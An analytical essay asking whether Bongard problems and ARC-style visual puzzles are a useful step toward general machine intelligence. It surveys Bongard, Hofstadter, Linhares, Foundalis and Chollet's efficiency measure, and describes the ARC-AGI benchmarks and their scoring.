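# Are Bongard-style visual puzzles a useful step toward general machine intelligence?

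## What a Bongard problem is, and three things claimed for it

A Bongard problem is a visual puzzle made of twelve small black-and-white drawings, six on each side of a dividing line. The solver must find and state the rule that separates the two sets. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, published a hundred of these puzzles in 1967 as a challenge to machines. AI researchers have kept returning to them, some because they want a hard test for their programs, and others because they suspect that a machine able to solve the puzzles would have a good part of what people mean by intelligence.

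In the fourth of the hundred puzzles, BP#4, the left side has shapes such as a triangle, an ellipse and a square, and every shape on the right has a notch or a dent in its edge. Some of the shapes are outlines and some are solid black, according to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems' entry *BP4 Convex vs. concave*, and the solver has to ignore that difference. The answer is "convex" for the left and "concave" for the right, though "no dents" and "dents" would do as well. Harry Foundalis, a cognitive scientist who put all hundred puzzles online, remarks in *Bongard Problem #4 (solution)* that people without training in geometry do not seem to use the geometric definition of convexity here, but notice the dent as a whole.

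BP#19 is harder. The Encyclopedia's entry, *BP19 Horizontal pinch vs. vertical pinch*, describes each drawing as the outline of a shape with two wide ends and a thin bridge between them, something like a dumbbell. The bridge runs horizontally in the drawings on the left and vertically in those on the right. Everyone knows the concepts of horizontal and vertical, but few people have a ready category for the thin part, and until they see it as a part with its own direction, the drawings look like odd blobs. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, call this part the "neck" and use it as their example of a visual feature that the solver has to perceive on the fly. They see the essence of a Bongard problem as the need to work out, afresh for each puzzle, what the basic features are.

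BP#19 is a slightly less pure example than it looks, because the puzzle before it, listed in the Encyclopedia as *BP18 "Pinched" shape*, already contrasts shapes that have a neck with shapes that do not. Bongard meant people to work through the hundred in order, and as Langenfeld and colleagues point out, the order introduces new concepts one at a time. Someone who has just solved BP#18 needs only to combine the neck with a direction, while someone who starts with BP#19 has to form the whole idea. The neck is then rarely needed again. Foundalis's *Index of Bongard Problems*, which covers nearly 400 problems, lists it in the solutions of problems 18, 19 and 20 and nowhere else. V. V. Maksimov, a colleague of Bongard's who wrote an early program for such puzzles, drew the practical lesson in *A System for Teaching the Classification of Geometric Patterns* (1975). Arguing against a then popular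 approach that relied on a dictionary of picture parts fixed in advance, he said that such a dictionary will fit only a very small number of problems.

### What counts as a solution

The left-hand rule must be true of all six pictures on the left and none on the right, and the reverse holds for the right-hand rule. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, give BP#21 as a case where one rule simply negates the other (a small figure is present, or it is not) and BP#25 as a case where it does not (black triangles against black circles). Foundalis, in the doctoral dissertation *Phaeaco* (2006), requires a solution to describe at least the left side correctly. The pictures within a set are independent examples in no particular order.

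The solver answers in words and gets no list of options. Maksimov pointed out that this changes the kind of search a program has to make. A program given five possible answers can try each one and keep the one that fits, but without a list it has to search through every rule its language can express, and the order of the search determines which rule it finds first. Researchers sometimes relax the format. *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024), a study of AI models, includes both an open version, in which the model has to supply a rule for each side, and a multiple-choice version.

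The order of search matters because more than one rule usually fits. Foundalis once showed the original BP#4 to a friend, who proposed that the shapes on the left were the simple ones from elementary geometry, such as a square, an ellipse and a triangle. That was true of all six and arguably a proper rule, so Foundalis replaced the square with a potato-like blob. Other rival rules fit no matter what is drawn. Contributors to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems note that every puzzle has "thoughtless" solutions, such as "is one of these six pictures" versus "is not one of them".

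A computer can make the same mistake without anyone intending it. Depeweg and colleagues measured standard properties of the shapes (position, area, perimeter) and gave them to an ordinary decision tree, a program that sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no tests. The tree did well on BP#2, which separates large shapes from small ones. Bongard's rule for BP#71 is that the left-hand pictures have a figure inside a figure inside a figure. The tree instead used tiny accidental differences in perimeter to sort all twelve pictures correctly, without learning anything about figures inside figures.

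Depeweg and colleagues conclude that a Bongard problem is best understood as a problem of communication. In most machine learning, the examples are a random sample of some category, but the designer of a Bongard problem picks each example to convey an idea and rule out wrong ones. The solver has to guess what the designer meant. Without the one picture in BP#21 where all the figures are small, for example, a reader might well decide that the rule has something to do with variety of size.

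That guess goes better for a solver who finds the same things natural as the designer did. Linhares (2000), in *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems*, imagines a sonar operator looking at BP#64, which shows ovals, crosses and small circles and is hard for most people. The operator sees submarines, mines and whales, and notices at once that the submarines are heading for the mines on one side and for the whales on the other. Linhares insists that geometry alone should still be enough to solve a valid problem. Contributors to the Encyclopedia are also fairly relaxed about the danger. They say that the intended rule ought to be by far the simplest, and they admit that nobody can define "simplest", but they report that people keep arriving at the same answers independently. If they are right, people find similar enough things natural for the puzzles to work. A machine may not, and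 Maksimov required from the start that the program find the same rule that people find, out of all the rules that fit.

### Bongard, his book and its readers

Bongard (1924–1971) studied physics at Moscow University and from 1958 used computers to study pattern recognition, which he considered fundamental to mental processing, according to the biography *Mikhail Moiseevich Bongard* on Foundalis's site. Between 1959 and 1961 he and colleagues wrote two programs that learned to classify, "Arithmetic" and "Geometry". He led the work on pattern recognition in a Moscow seminar run by the mathematician A. S. Kronrod. There he also wrote a program called "Kora", which stayed in use long afterwards, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Some of this work was practical, such as the use of a learning program to identify oil reservoirs, described in a 1966 paper. His book *The Problem of Recognition*,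 published in 1967, contains the hundred puzzles in an appendix. An English translation followed in 1970. Bongard died in 1971 on a hiking expedition in the Pamir Mountains.

The sources agree that Bongard meant the puzzles as a challenge to machines, but they differ on how broad the challenge was. The Encyclopedia calls it a general intelligence challenge. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of the field, calls it a challenge for artificial intelligence systems. Depeweg and colleagues give a narrower, more detailed account, in which the puzzles were a testbed for intelligent *vision* systems, built to show that the pattern-recognition tools of the day were inadequate.

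Linhares explains why a standard method of the 1960s was inadequate. It turned each picture into a list of measurements, treated the list as a point in a space with many dimensions, and looked for a flat boundary with one class of points on each side. In a Bongard problem the two classes are so intermixed that no flat boundary separates them. Bongard thought the perceptron, an early neural network, would fail for similar reasons. His book also set out a plan for a program that could do better, which Maksimov followed. Still, the broader reading has some basis, because someone who believes that pattern recognition underlies all thinking will not see a sharp line between a test of vision and a test of intelligence.

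The broader reading comes mostly from Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist who came across the translation while writing *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). According to Foundalis, who later studied in Hofstadter's research group, the appendix of Bongard's book impressed Hofstadter more than the main text. Hofstadter discussed several of the puzzles in a section headed "Bongard Problems", which gave them their name, and wrote that the skill of solving them lies close to the core of intelligence. He had also drawn 56 new ones, which relied less on simple shapes and more on abstract relations and analogies. Foundalis added 44 more to make 200. Anyone can now contribute to the Encyclopedia, and a copy of the collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, holds about 1,290.

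### Related puzzles

Three other kinds of task often come up in arguments about Bongard problems. In Raven's matrices, a staple of human IQ tests, the solver sees a grid of patterns with one cell missing and picks the missing piece from a list. Langenfeld and colleagues think these matrices require longer chains of logic than Bongard problems but much less visual perception. Bongard datasets for machine learning use software to produce puzzles in quantity. In Bongard-LOGO, for example, which NVIDIA researchers presented as a scaled-up version of the original hundred problems, a program draws the shapes. In these datasets the solver usually decides which side a new picture belongs on instead of stating a rule, so blind guessing scores 50%. In ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus that François Chollet published in 2019, the solver sees examples of coloured grids before and after an unstated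 change and has to draw the result for a new grid.

In all of these, the solver works out an unstated rule from a few visual examples. "Bongard-style task" here covers the Bongard problems, the datasets and ARC; Raven's matrices are an older, related test from psychology. In practice, the tasks differ mainly in the form of the answer. An answer in words shows what rule the solver had in mind, but somebody has to judge it, and judges can disagree (Langenfeld and colleagues used two people and counted a rule as correct only when both accepted it). A choice between options is easy to mark but can be right by luck. A drawn grid is also easy to mark and is hard to get right by luck, but it doesn't state the rule.

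### Three claims

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and do well at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, as people can. A program that does well only at tasks it has practised, whether one or a thousand, does not have it.

The boldest claim about the puzzles, the sufficiency claim, is that a machine able to solve them would be generally intelligent, or nearly so. Hofstadter made a similar claim about chess in 1979, guessing that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", which might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled the passage after IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Similarly, a special-purpose program that solved all hundred Bongard problems and could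 do nothing else would refute the sufficiency claim.

Even if only a generally intelligent machine could solve all hundred problems, partial scores would not necessarily mean much. Programmers might get from ten problems to sixty by writing a separate trick for each, without making their programs any more intelligent in general. The machine that solved all hundred might come out of work on language and use nothing learned from work on the puzzles.

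The progress claim is that when those intermediate scores rise, general ability is rising too. A child's vocabulary is a fair comparison. It tends to grow along with the rest of the child's education, so a teacher can learn something useful from a vocabulary test, even though knowing every word in the dictionary is not an education and memorising the dictionary is not the way to get one. Bongard-style tasks might work like that. Better training might improve AI models at the puzzles and at most other things together, even if a model with a perfect score still could not plan a week's work and engineers learned nothing from the puzzles about how to build the next model. The test of the claim is how closely the scores follow performance on other, different tasks.

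The last claim, the method claim, is that work on the puzzles yields methods that general intelligence needs. Depeweg and colleagues lean this way when they treat the puzzles as a guide to how a vision system should represent what it sees. Maksimov did too, offering the program as an illustration of a general principle without trying to cover all of Bongard's problems. If someone building a solver found a good way for a program to abandon its first description of a picture and try another, and engineers later used the technique in household robots, the method claim would be true. This would hold even if the solver could do nothing except Bongard problems and puzzle scores were useless for ranking other systems. Puzzle scores are therefore not evidence for or against the claim. The relevant evidence is whether the techniques were later needed outside the puzzles.

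## The case that solving Bongard problems comes close to general intelligence

A programmer could write a routine for BP#2 that compares areas, another for BP#3 that checks whether a shape is solid or only an outline, and so on through Bongard's book, but each routine would be useless on the next problem. The plan in the book was for one program that would find the rule in problem after problem. Maksimov, who tried to build it, describes how such a program has to work. It has a single stock of elementary operations, such as isolating a shape's contour, filling it in or measuring its slope, and it tries new combinations of them for each problem until one separates the left side from the right. A good operation is useful in many problems. For example, filling in a shape's dents leaves a convex shape unchanged, so the program can also use this operation to identify convex shapes.

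A further difficulty, Maksimov points out, is that people mean different things by a word like "big" or "inside" from one problem to the next, and sometimes even in two pictures of the same problem. The large shapes in BP#2 are large only compared with the shapes on the other side, so a program could not reuse a fixed threshold for "large" in other problems.

As far as the sources show, Bongard's ambition concerned perception. According to Linhares, he was convinced that the problems captured the core of the problem of perception. Foundalis (2006), in *Phaeaco*, adds that he kept to flat, still, black-and-white figures because the computers available to him could not have handled more. The puzzles therefore look narrow partly for practical reasons, and Bongard may well have expected a program that solved them properly to extend to richer pictures. That is a weaker claim than saying the program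 would have general intelligence, which Hofstadter came much closer to claiming.

### The program Hofstadter imagined

In the chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* called "Artificial Intelligence: Prospects", Hofstadter put the skill of solving Bongard problems "very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence", "if there is such a thing". Most of his argument is in the design of a program that he sketched there. He took the general idea from HEARSAY-II, a speech-understanding system that worked back and forth between the sound wave and its guesses about the sentence. Linhares reports that Hofstadter never built the program, given the computers of the day and the size of the task.

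*Bongard Problems* (Hodges, 2026) describes the design stage by stage. A preprocessor first picks out the salient features of each picture and labels them from a small vocabulary, with terms such as "line segment", "curve" and "horizontal". Using some knowledge of elementary shapes, it then adds labels such as "circle" and "right angle". Next, the program looks for relations among the labelled things, such as whether one is to the right of another or several are evenly spaced. It then describes its own descriptions by looking for regularities across those of the separate pictures. When the descriptions of several pictures start to agree, they trigger what Hofstadter called sameness-detectors.

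A program like this could generate endless true descriptions of the twelve drawings, nearly all of them useless. Hofstadter therefore gave it ways to focus on one part of a picture and to filter for one kind of property. He also gave it a concept network that links every noun and adjective the program knows to related ones. When an idea almost fits, the program can follow a link to a related concept and try that instead of discarding the idea.

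BP#10 shows why all this machinery might be necessary. The solution is that the outlines on the left are roughly triangular and those on the right roughly quadrilateral, but some of the "triangles" have zigzags for sides and others have smooth curves. The preprocessor would return dozens of short segments and corners for a zigzag figure, and a few curves for a smooth one. It would not find a triangle in either, because neither has three straight sides. A sameness-detector might detect "one outline", but that is true of the pictures on both sides, so the program would have to drop it. Counting corners would also fail, since a zigzag triangle can have more corners than a plainer quadrilateral.

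The program gets past this by slipping from one concept to a related one. Its concept network would link "zigzag" to "line", because both run from one place to another. If the program follows that link, ignores the small-scale wobble and attends only to the overall direction of each stretch, the zigzag figure has three sides. If the same treatment gives the curved figures three sides as well, one sameness-detector finds "triangle" across the whole left side, and another finds "quadrilateral" across the right. By then, a guess about the answer has led the program to redescribe pictures it had already processed.

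Linhares thinks this kind of slip goes deeper than cleaning up a messy drawing, because the zigzag is already a clear structure and the solver replaces it with another clear structure. When the solver calls the zigzag a "line", it also acquires the properties of a line, including straightness. Linhares points out that one can easily imagine a Bongard problem of straight zigzags against curved zigzags, although no zigzag is straight.

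Hofstadter's claim is persuasive mainly because nothing in the design is specific to puzzles. Scientists also build a description, find that it does not fit and rebuild it, a comparison Hofstadter himself drew. Hodges makes a related point against people who dismiss today's AI as mere pattern matching. Hofstadter called the puzzles a task for pattern-recognizers, but his pattern-recognizer has to decide what matters, discard true but irrelevant observations and revise its own concepts. Hodges argues that once a program does all that, it is hard to say where pattern recognition ends and reasoning begins. I think this is right, but it settles less than it seems to, because if "pattern matching" covers everything from comparing areas to revising concepts, calling the puzzles pattern matching is neither an objection nor a recommendation.

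Hodges also finds modern counterparts for several parts of the design. The preprocessor resembles the way image-recognition networks learn useful features, and the concept network resembles word embeddings, which place related words close together in a space of numbers. But Hofstadter wanted a list of named concepts, while the networks learn long strings of numbers that nobody has named. The resemblance is some evidence that Hofstadter saw what a perceiving machine would need. But engineers developed these techniques by working on photographs and text, so it is not evidence that work on Bongard problems produced them.

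### Why seeing cannot finish before thinking starts

Linhares gives the most careful argument that the puzzles are hard in a way that matters. A natural design for a solver has a perception module that turns each picture into a description ("a triangle and a line segment") and a separate reasoning module that searches the descriptions for a rule. He argues that no such perception module can work.

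BP#6 contrasts triangles with quadrilaterals, so the solver has to treat a triangle as one object. In BP#85 and BP#91, it has to treat the same shape as three line segments. Similarly, a line crossed by another counts as one line in BP#85 but as separate pieces in BP#87. A module that looks at one picture at a time cannot determine which description the problem requires. If it looks at the other pictures to find out, it is already comparing them for similarities and differences, which the reasoning module was supposed to do.

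Linhares takes this to its limit with a puzzle of his own in which the same picture appears on both sides. It counts as one line segment on the left and two on the right, and the solver can work out which from the other pictures on each side. He admits that the puzzle slightly stretches the definition of a Bongard problem, and that Bongard never went that far.

Linhares argues that it would not be enough for the module to pass on several descriptions, or to note that a triangle has "threeness" in it. A solver can also cut a triangle into two pieces, or some other number, and nothing in the picture determines in advance which cuts are worth recording. A larger vocabulary would not help for long either. He asks the reader to imagine describing the blobs of BP#19 or BP#20 over the telephone, before solving the problem, to someone who has not seen them.

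Linhares argues convincingly that a solver cannot settle what the objects are until it has some idea of the rule. A first stage could still be useful, though. It could pass on a detailed record of edges, positions and directions without grouping them, and a later stage could then read the record as one triangle or as three lines. The argument does rule out committing early to one short description, which some programs of the time relied on. In one of them, users typed in the triangles and circles as ready-made objects.

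### Foundalis's reasons, and his departure

Foundalis came to Bongard problems through Hofstadter. As a graduate student he had drawn diagrams of how concepts might connect, and he found nearly the same diagrams on page 652 of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He joined Hofstadter's research group and built a solver, Phaeaco. He describes it primarily as a general design for cognition, and the Bongard problems as a "litmus test" for the principles behind it.

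Foundalis supports this claim by matching particular problems to mental abilities. Someone who has never seen an alphabet and is shown the letter A in many typefaces will form a kind of summary, in which the two long strokes lean within certain limits and the crossbar usually sits near the middle, and could then draw a typical example. Every Bongard problem requires a summary like that for each side. BP#166 requires clustering, since people cannot help seeing its dots as groups, and Foundalis believes the same mechanism lets us tell leaves from pebbles on the ground. BP#97, which has a triangle made of small circles, lies somewhere between pattern matching and analogy-making, and he sees no sharp line between the two.

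BP#100 requires long-term memory. Its two sides show the Cyrillic letters А and Б in various forms, and six examples of each are too few to define either letter, so only someone who already knows them can find the rule. This supports Foundalis, but it also counts against the idea that the puzzles test a pure faculty, because a brilliant solver who had never seen the Cyrillic alphabet would fail. Linhares makes a similar point about BP#52, which depends on arrows. People learn to follow arrows in infancy, and an alien intelligence that had never come across them would find the problem very hard.

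A standard objection to work of this kind is that it repeats a mistake of early AI researchers, who often studied toy worlds, such as simulated blocks on a table top, and assumed that real-world details could be added later. The details turned out to be the hard part. Foundalis answers that he is using the puzzles to test principles and doesn't claim to have automated vision. He also argues that there is no fixed limit on what Bongard problems can include. Later problems in his collection of 200 add shades of grey, movement shown as a series of snapshots, and gravity (BP#199 separates objects that would stay standing from objects that would topple). In BP#175 the solver has to work out whether a small object could get out through an opening in a larger one, sometimes by turning on the way. Every box of BP#200 contains a miniature Bongard problem.

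Under the second answer, people can draw Bongard problems about anything, so a machine that solved every possible one would presumably need to know physics, several alphabets and a good deal about people. It would be reasonable to call that machine generally intelligent. But "Bongard problems" would then be a format for asking about everything, and the claim would no longer concern the hundred in the book. A machine could solve all of those without knowing, for example, which objects fall over.

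Foundalis warns readers of his website that solving the problems quickly is evidence for only some specific aspects of human intelligence, and he reports from his experiments that otherwise average people are sometimes surprisingly good at it. In *Why I stopped working on the Bongard Problems* (Foundalis, 2007), he writes that creating just any program that solves them "is not remarkable at all". He cares about how the program solves them, since some solvers are mechanical and teach us nothing.

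That essay explains why he gave up the work after the summer of 2006. He feared that research on human-like cognition would eventually produce robots that could pass for people and carry small nuclear bombs. He also gave a nearer-term example, a drone that used image processing like Phaeaco's to pick out city blocks and bomb one of them. His critics replied that a theory of cognition is more like Newton's calculus, which gunners have used without anyone blaming Newton, and that human suicide bombers were already doing what he feared without advanced technology. He found these points hard to answer, and in 2011 he began again, working alone. The episode shows that he seriously expected what he learned from the puzzles to carry over to the rest of the world, since a technique that only solved puzzles would not have been dangerous, but it is not evidence that he was right.

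### The argument as premises and conclusion

Put as strongly as its holders would allow, the argument runs as follows.

1. A program that solves Bongard problems in general, with no special trick for each, must form concepts from a few examples, decide for itself what the objects are, and revise its descriptions when they do not help.
2. General intelligence depends on these same abilities.
3. Therefore a program that solves Bongard problems in general has general intelligence, or most of it.

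The second premise is the easiest to accept, because people need to see one thing as another, and to change their minds about what they are looking at, in almost everything they do.

The first premise depends on the word "must". Hofstadter and Linhares describe what solving the problems seems to take, based mostly on how people solve them, and a machine might find another way. Hofstadter used the same kind of reasoning when he guessed that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. Davis recalls that the guess seemed far-fetched even in 1979. Bongard problems are a better candidate than chess for requiring general intelligence, because their rules are unstated and differ every time, so a program has no fixed game to search. Even so, a program could conceivably solve them by trying an enormous stock of ready-made concepts without revising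 any, and Foundalis's remark about mechanical solvers suggests that he thought so too.

The bigger gap is between the premises and the conclusion, because the premises imply only that the solver has some of the abilities that general intelligence needs. Linhares cites HEARSAY-II to show that machines can let a raw signal and its interpretation influence each other, which it did with speech. He regards this interaction as central, but HEARSAY-II could do nothing else, so a machine can have it without any general intelligence.

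A solver of Bongard problems sees twelve still pictures, chosen by someone who wants to be understood, and gives one answer. It never has to notice that information is missing and find it, keep a plan going for a week, or recover from its own mistake after that mistake has changed the situation.

A defender could answer that these abilities are peripheral and that the puzzles test the core of intelligence. "Core" may mean the hardest ingredient, which every intelligent system must include, but a machine could have that and still lack the other abilities. It may also mean the source from which the other abilities grow. Hofstadter leaned toward this second meaning, since he came to believe that recognition and analogy underlie all thinking. If he is right, it is much more plausible that solving Bongard problems comes close to general intelligence. Solving the puzzles cannot show that he is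 right, however, because someone who doubts his theory will just see a machine that is good at puzzles. Only evidence about whether the other abilities develop along with puzzle-solving skill could settle the question.

Linhares, Foundalis and Bongard make weaker claims than this argument does. Linhares reasons in the opposite direction. He says a machine that could grasp musical styles, theorems and chess threats would have to be able to see a thing in several ways, and that this ability belongs to the nature of intelligence. Every intelligent machine would therefore have the ability, but this leaves open whether every machine that has it is intelligent. His claim is a version of the method claim, as is Foundalis's. Going by Maksimov's and Linhares's accounts, so is Bongard's plan, though it concerns perception rather than intelligence.

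Hofstadter's position is less clear. His phrase "very close to the core" comes nearer to the sufficiency claim than anything the others wrote, and his guess about chess shows that he was willing to make such a claim outright. But he hedged the sentence about Bongard problems, and he worked on them by designing a program that might explain how people think. Later, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he granted that Deep Blue played very good chess but asked what anyone learned from that about how people play. By that standard, a perfect score on the hundred problems would interest him only if the program solved them in something like the way people do. None of these authors argues that a rising score is a sign of rising general ability, and the score hardly mattered to Hofstadter and Foundalis.

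## The case that puzzles of this kind can measure progress toward general intelligence

François Chollet, the software engineer who created ARC, argues that scores on visual puzzles can be a sign of general ability, as long as the test's designers rule out ways to score well without it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts with the usual way of measuring progress in AI, which is to choose a task that seems to need intelligence, such as chess, and build a program that beats people at it. Chollet thinks such a win shows very little about the program's intelligence, because developers who know the task in advance can write their own knowledge of it into the program, or give the program so much training data that hardly any situation in the test is new.

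One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

Someone who plays chess well had to learn it in part of one lifetime, using abilities that also serve for other things, so their skill is some evidence that they are a good general learner. Hofstadter applied this inference to machines in his guess about chess, but it fails there. In a hand-written chess program, most of the intelligence comes from the programmers.

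### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the test went beyond the practice. His formula, without a few superscripts, is:

$$I_{IS,\,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

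The three quantities in the fraction depend on algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of $x$, written $H(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$, and $H(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when $y$ is already available. $Sol_T$ is the shortest program that does well enough at task $T$.

- $IS$ is the intelligent system, $scope$ is the set of tasks on which someone wants to judge it, and $T$ is one of those tasks. The formula averages over all of them.
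- $\theta_T$ is the score that counts as good enough at the task. $\omega_T$ is a weight for how much the judge values skill at it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning the series of situations and feedback that the system meets in training. $Cur_T$ is the set of curricula that would get the system to the required score, and $P_C$ is the probability of each one.
- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, or $H(Sol_T \mid TrainSol_{T,C})\,/\,H(Sol_T)$, where $TrainSol_{T,C}$ is the shortest program that fits the training material perfectly. It is near 0 when that program almost solves the task, and near 1 when it is hardly any help.
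- $P_{IS,T}$ stands for priors (it has nothing to do with the probability $P_C$). It is the share of the solution that the system had before training began, $[H(Sol_T) - H(Sol_T \mid IS_{start})]\,/\,H(Sol_T)$.
- $E$ is experience, the share of the solution that the training data supplied. Chollet adds it up step by step and counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system.

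Suppose two systems learn the same card game and both score 80% on a test of it. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. System A's designers built in 100 of those bits, such as the fact that cards have suits and ranks, and the system got another 300 from playing a few dozen games. The shortest program that fits those few games is still missing 600 of the 1,000 bits. System B's designers built in 400 bits of strategy, and the system got the other 600 from millions of recorded games. The shortest program that fits all those games is missing only 100 bits.

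If the card game is the only task, its weight is 1, and each system had only one possible curriculum, then A's intelligence is 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.2 and B's is 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.08. Their test scores are equal, but by Chollet's measure A is fifteen times as intelligent, because it worked out for itself most of what B was given.

Nobody can do this calculation for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Language models add another difficulty, because they have been trained on much of the internet before they take any test. That training belongs in the denominator, as priors or as experience depending on when the count starts, but nobody knows how much of it is relevant to a given task. The formula also leaves out computing power, time and energy, though Chollet accepts that these are kinds of efficiency too.

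Some critics doubt that intelligence should be defined as the efficient acquisition of skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that this covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of it. That is nearly enough to support the claim that these puzzles can measure progress, because a measure can be useful without capturing everything about intelligence.

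### How an ARC task works

Chollet designed ARC to avoid the impossible calculation of how much knowledge and experience each solver brings to a test. If every solver needs the same small stock of knowledge and sees the same few examples, these amounts should be roughly equal, and differences in score should come from how well the solvers generalise.

In one task in the 2019 paper, each input grid has small coloured shapes scattered over it, some of them repeated. The output grid is much smaller and contains a single shape. By comparing a few pairs of grids, the solver can work out that the output is always the shape that appears most often. The solver then gets a new input grid and must choose the size of the output grid and fill it in. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though Chollet allowed three attempts.

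Someone who solves this task has to see a patch of neighbouring cells as one object, recognise two copies of it as the same, and count. Chollet limited ARC to knowledge of this sort, which developmental psychologists think people have from birth or acquire very early. His list also includes the ideas that objects persist and can touch or block each other and that some things act toward a goal, as well as simple geometry such as symmetry and inside versus outside. The tasks require no language or facts about the world. Chollet's rules would exclude Bongard's problems with Cyrillic letters and arrows.

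To guard against memorising, Chollet gave each task its own rule, so the answer to one is no help with another, and kept some of the tasks secret. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original set had 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, and 100 private ones for competitions. He kept some secret to test what he calls developer-aware generalisation, in which the problems are new to both the system and the people who built it. If every task were public, a programmer could write a routine for each, as someone could for Bongard's hundred puzzles.

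As with Bongard's puzzles, a person designs every ARC task by hand around an idea, and the solver has to decide which parts of the picture go together before any rule makes sense. But Chollet's 102 references include neither Bongard nor Hofstadter. The most similar tests he names are Raven's matrices and the C-Test, a set of sequence puzzles that uses algorithmic complexity to set the difficulty.

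An important difference between Bongard problems and ARC is how easily a computer can check a proposed rule. In a Bongard problem, it has to decide whether the rule is true of each drawing, which may itself be hard if the rule is, for example, that a blob is "pinched". In ARC, it can apply the rule to the example inputs and compare the results with the correct outputs cell by cell. A program can therefore try enormous numbers of rules on an ARC puzzle without understanding any of them.

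Chollet himself listed several weaknesses of ARC. He had no measure of how far the hidden tasks differed from the public ones, and he worried that about a thousand tasks might not be varied enough. He also wrote that he had not established the test's validity, meaning nobody had shown that ARC scores predict how well a system does at anything else, which is a serious gap if the scores are used to measure progress. His main support for using ARC this way was that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success at many other mental tasks, but those people had not trained on millions of practice puzzles.

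### ARC-AGI-2 and the limits of a fixed puzzle set

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, later set up the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs competitions on the puzzles. In the first competition, held in 2020 before the foundation existed, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks. Together, the entries solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search, which tries large numbers of possible rules. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the test might reward computing power instead of the kind of reasoning they wanted to measure.

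The private tasks had also become less secret, because the foundation and its predecessors used the same 100 in four competitions and told entrants their scores about 10,000 times. Each score reveals almost nothing about the tasks, but a team that repeatedly adjusts its program and checks its score can end up fitting them without ever seeing them. A separate survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), reports that most of the original tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning.

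ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the coloured grids but combines several rules in a task or makes one rule depend on another. In one task, the solver has to stack shapes on the left or right side of the grid, depending on the colour of their outlines. Another has a key made of coloured rectangles with holes in them, and each shape must take the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The solver has to work out that the rectangles are a code before the rest of the grid makes sense. Combining rules makes blind search much harder, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with each added step.

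The foundation also tested the new tasks on more than 400 members of the public. It reports that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, meaning that at least two testers solved each task. Across all attempts, people solved 66% of the test grids they tried. Both figures matter when comparing a machine with "human level", since a typical person scores well below 100%.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of finding out

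*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the next version, ARC-AGI-3, as the "first major format change" since 2019. The solver plays small games on a 64-by-64 grid, using a few keys and sometimes clicking on a cell, without being told the controls or the goal. In one game, the player can rotate a container and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model Opus 4.7 found out within six moves what the rotating and dipping keys did, but never worked out that it should turn the container before dipping it to match the target.

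The foundation explains its two reasons for the change in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). One was that a puzzle that shows all its examples at once tests only part of what an agent needs. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to explore, form an idea of how the game works, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win, changing the plan when it fails.

The other reason was that developers could now improve at the older puzzles by spending more on training. A company can have a model invent new ARC-style tasks and solve them, check the solutions by computer, and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this until it has covered most kinds of task. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence includes a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning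 still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it does not show how many of its correct answers came from that training.

ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The public games are deliberately easier and leave out many of the ideas in the private ones. A developer who practises on the public games learns the format but not much about the private ones.

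The scoring comes closer to Chollet's formula than a simple count of solved puzzles would. For each level of a game, the score depends on the number of actions $a$ that the AI took and the number $h$ that a person took when playing for the first time:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Ten members of the public try each game, and $h$ comes from roughly the middle performer among those who finished the level. If that person needed 10 actions, an AI that also needs 10 gets full credit for the level. With 20 actions it gets 25%, and with 100 it gets 1%. Squaring the ratio is a way to punish blind trial and error, and the foundation normally stops a model after five times the human number of actions, when it could earn at most 4% anyway. The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for a lucky exploit. (The paper says that a level can score up to 115%, but squaring the cap gives about 132%.)

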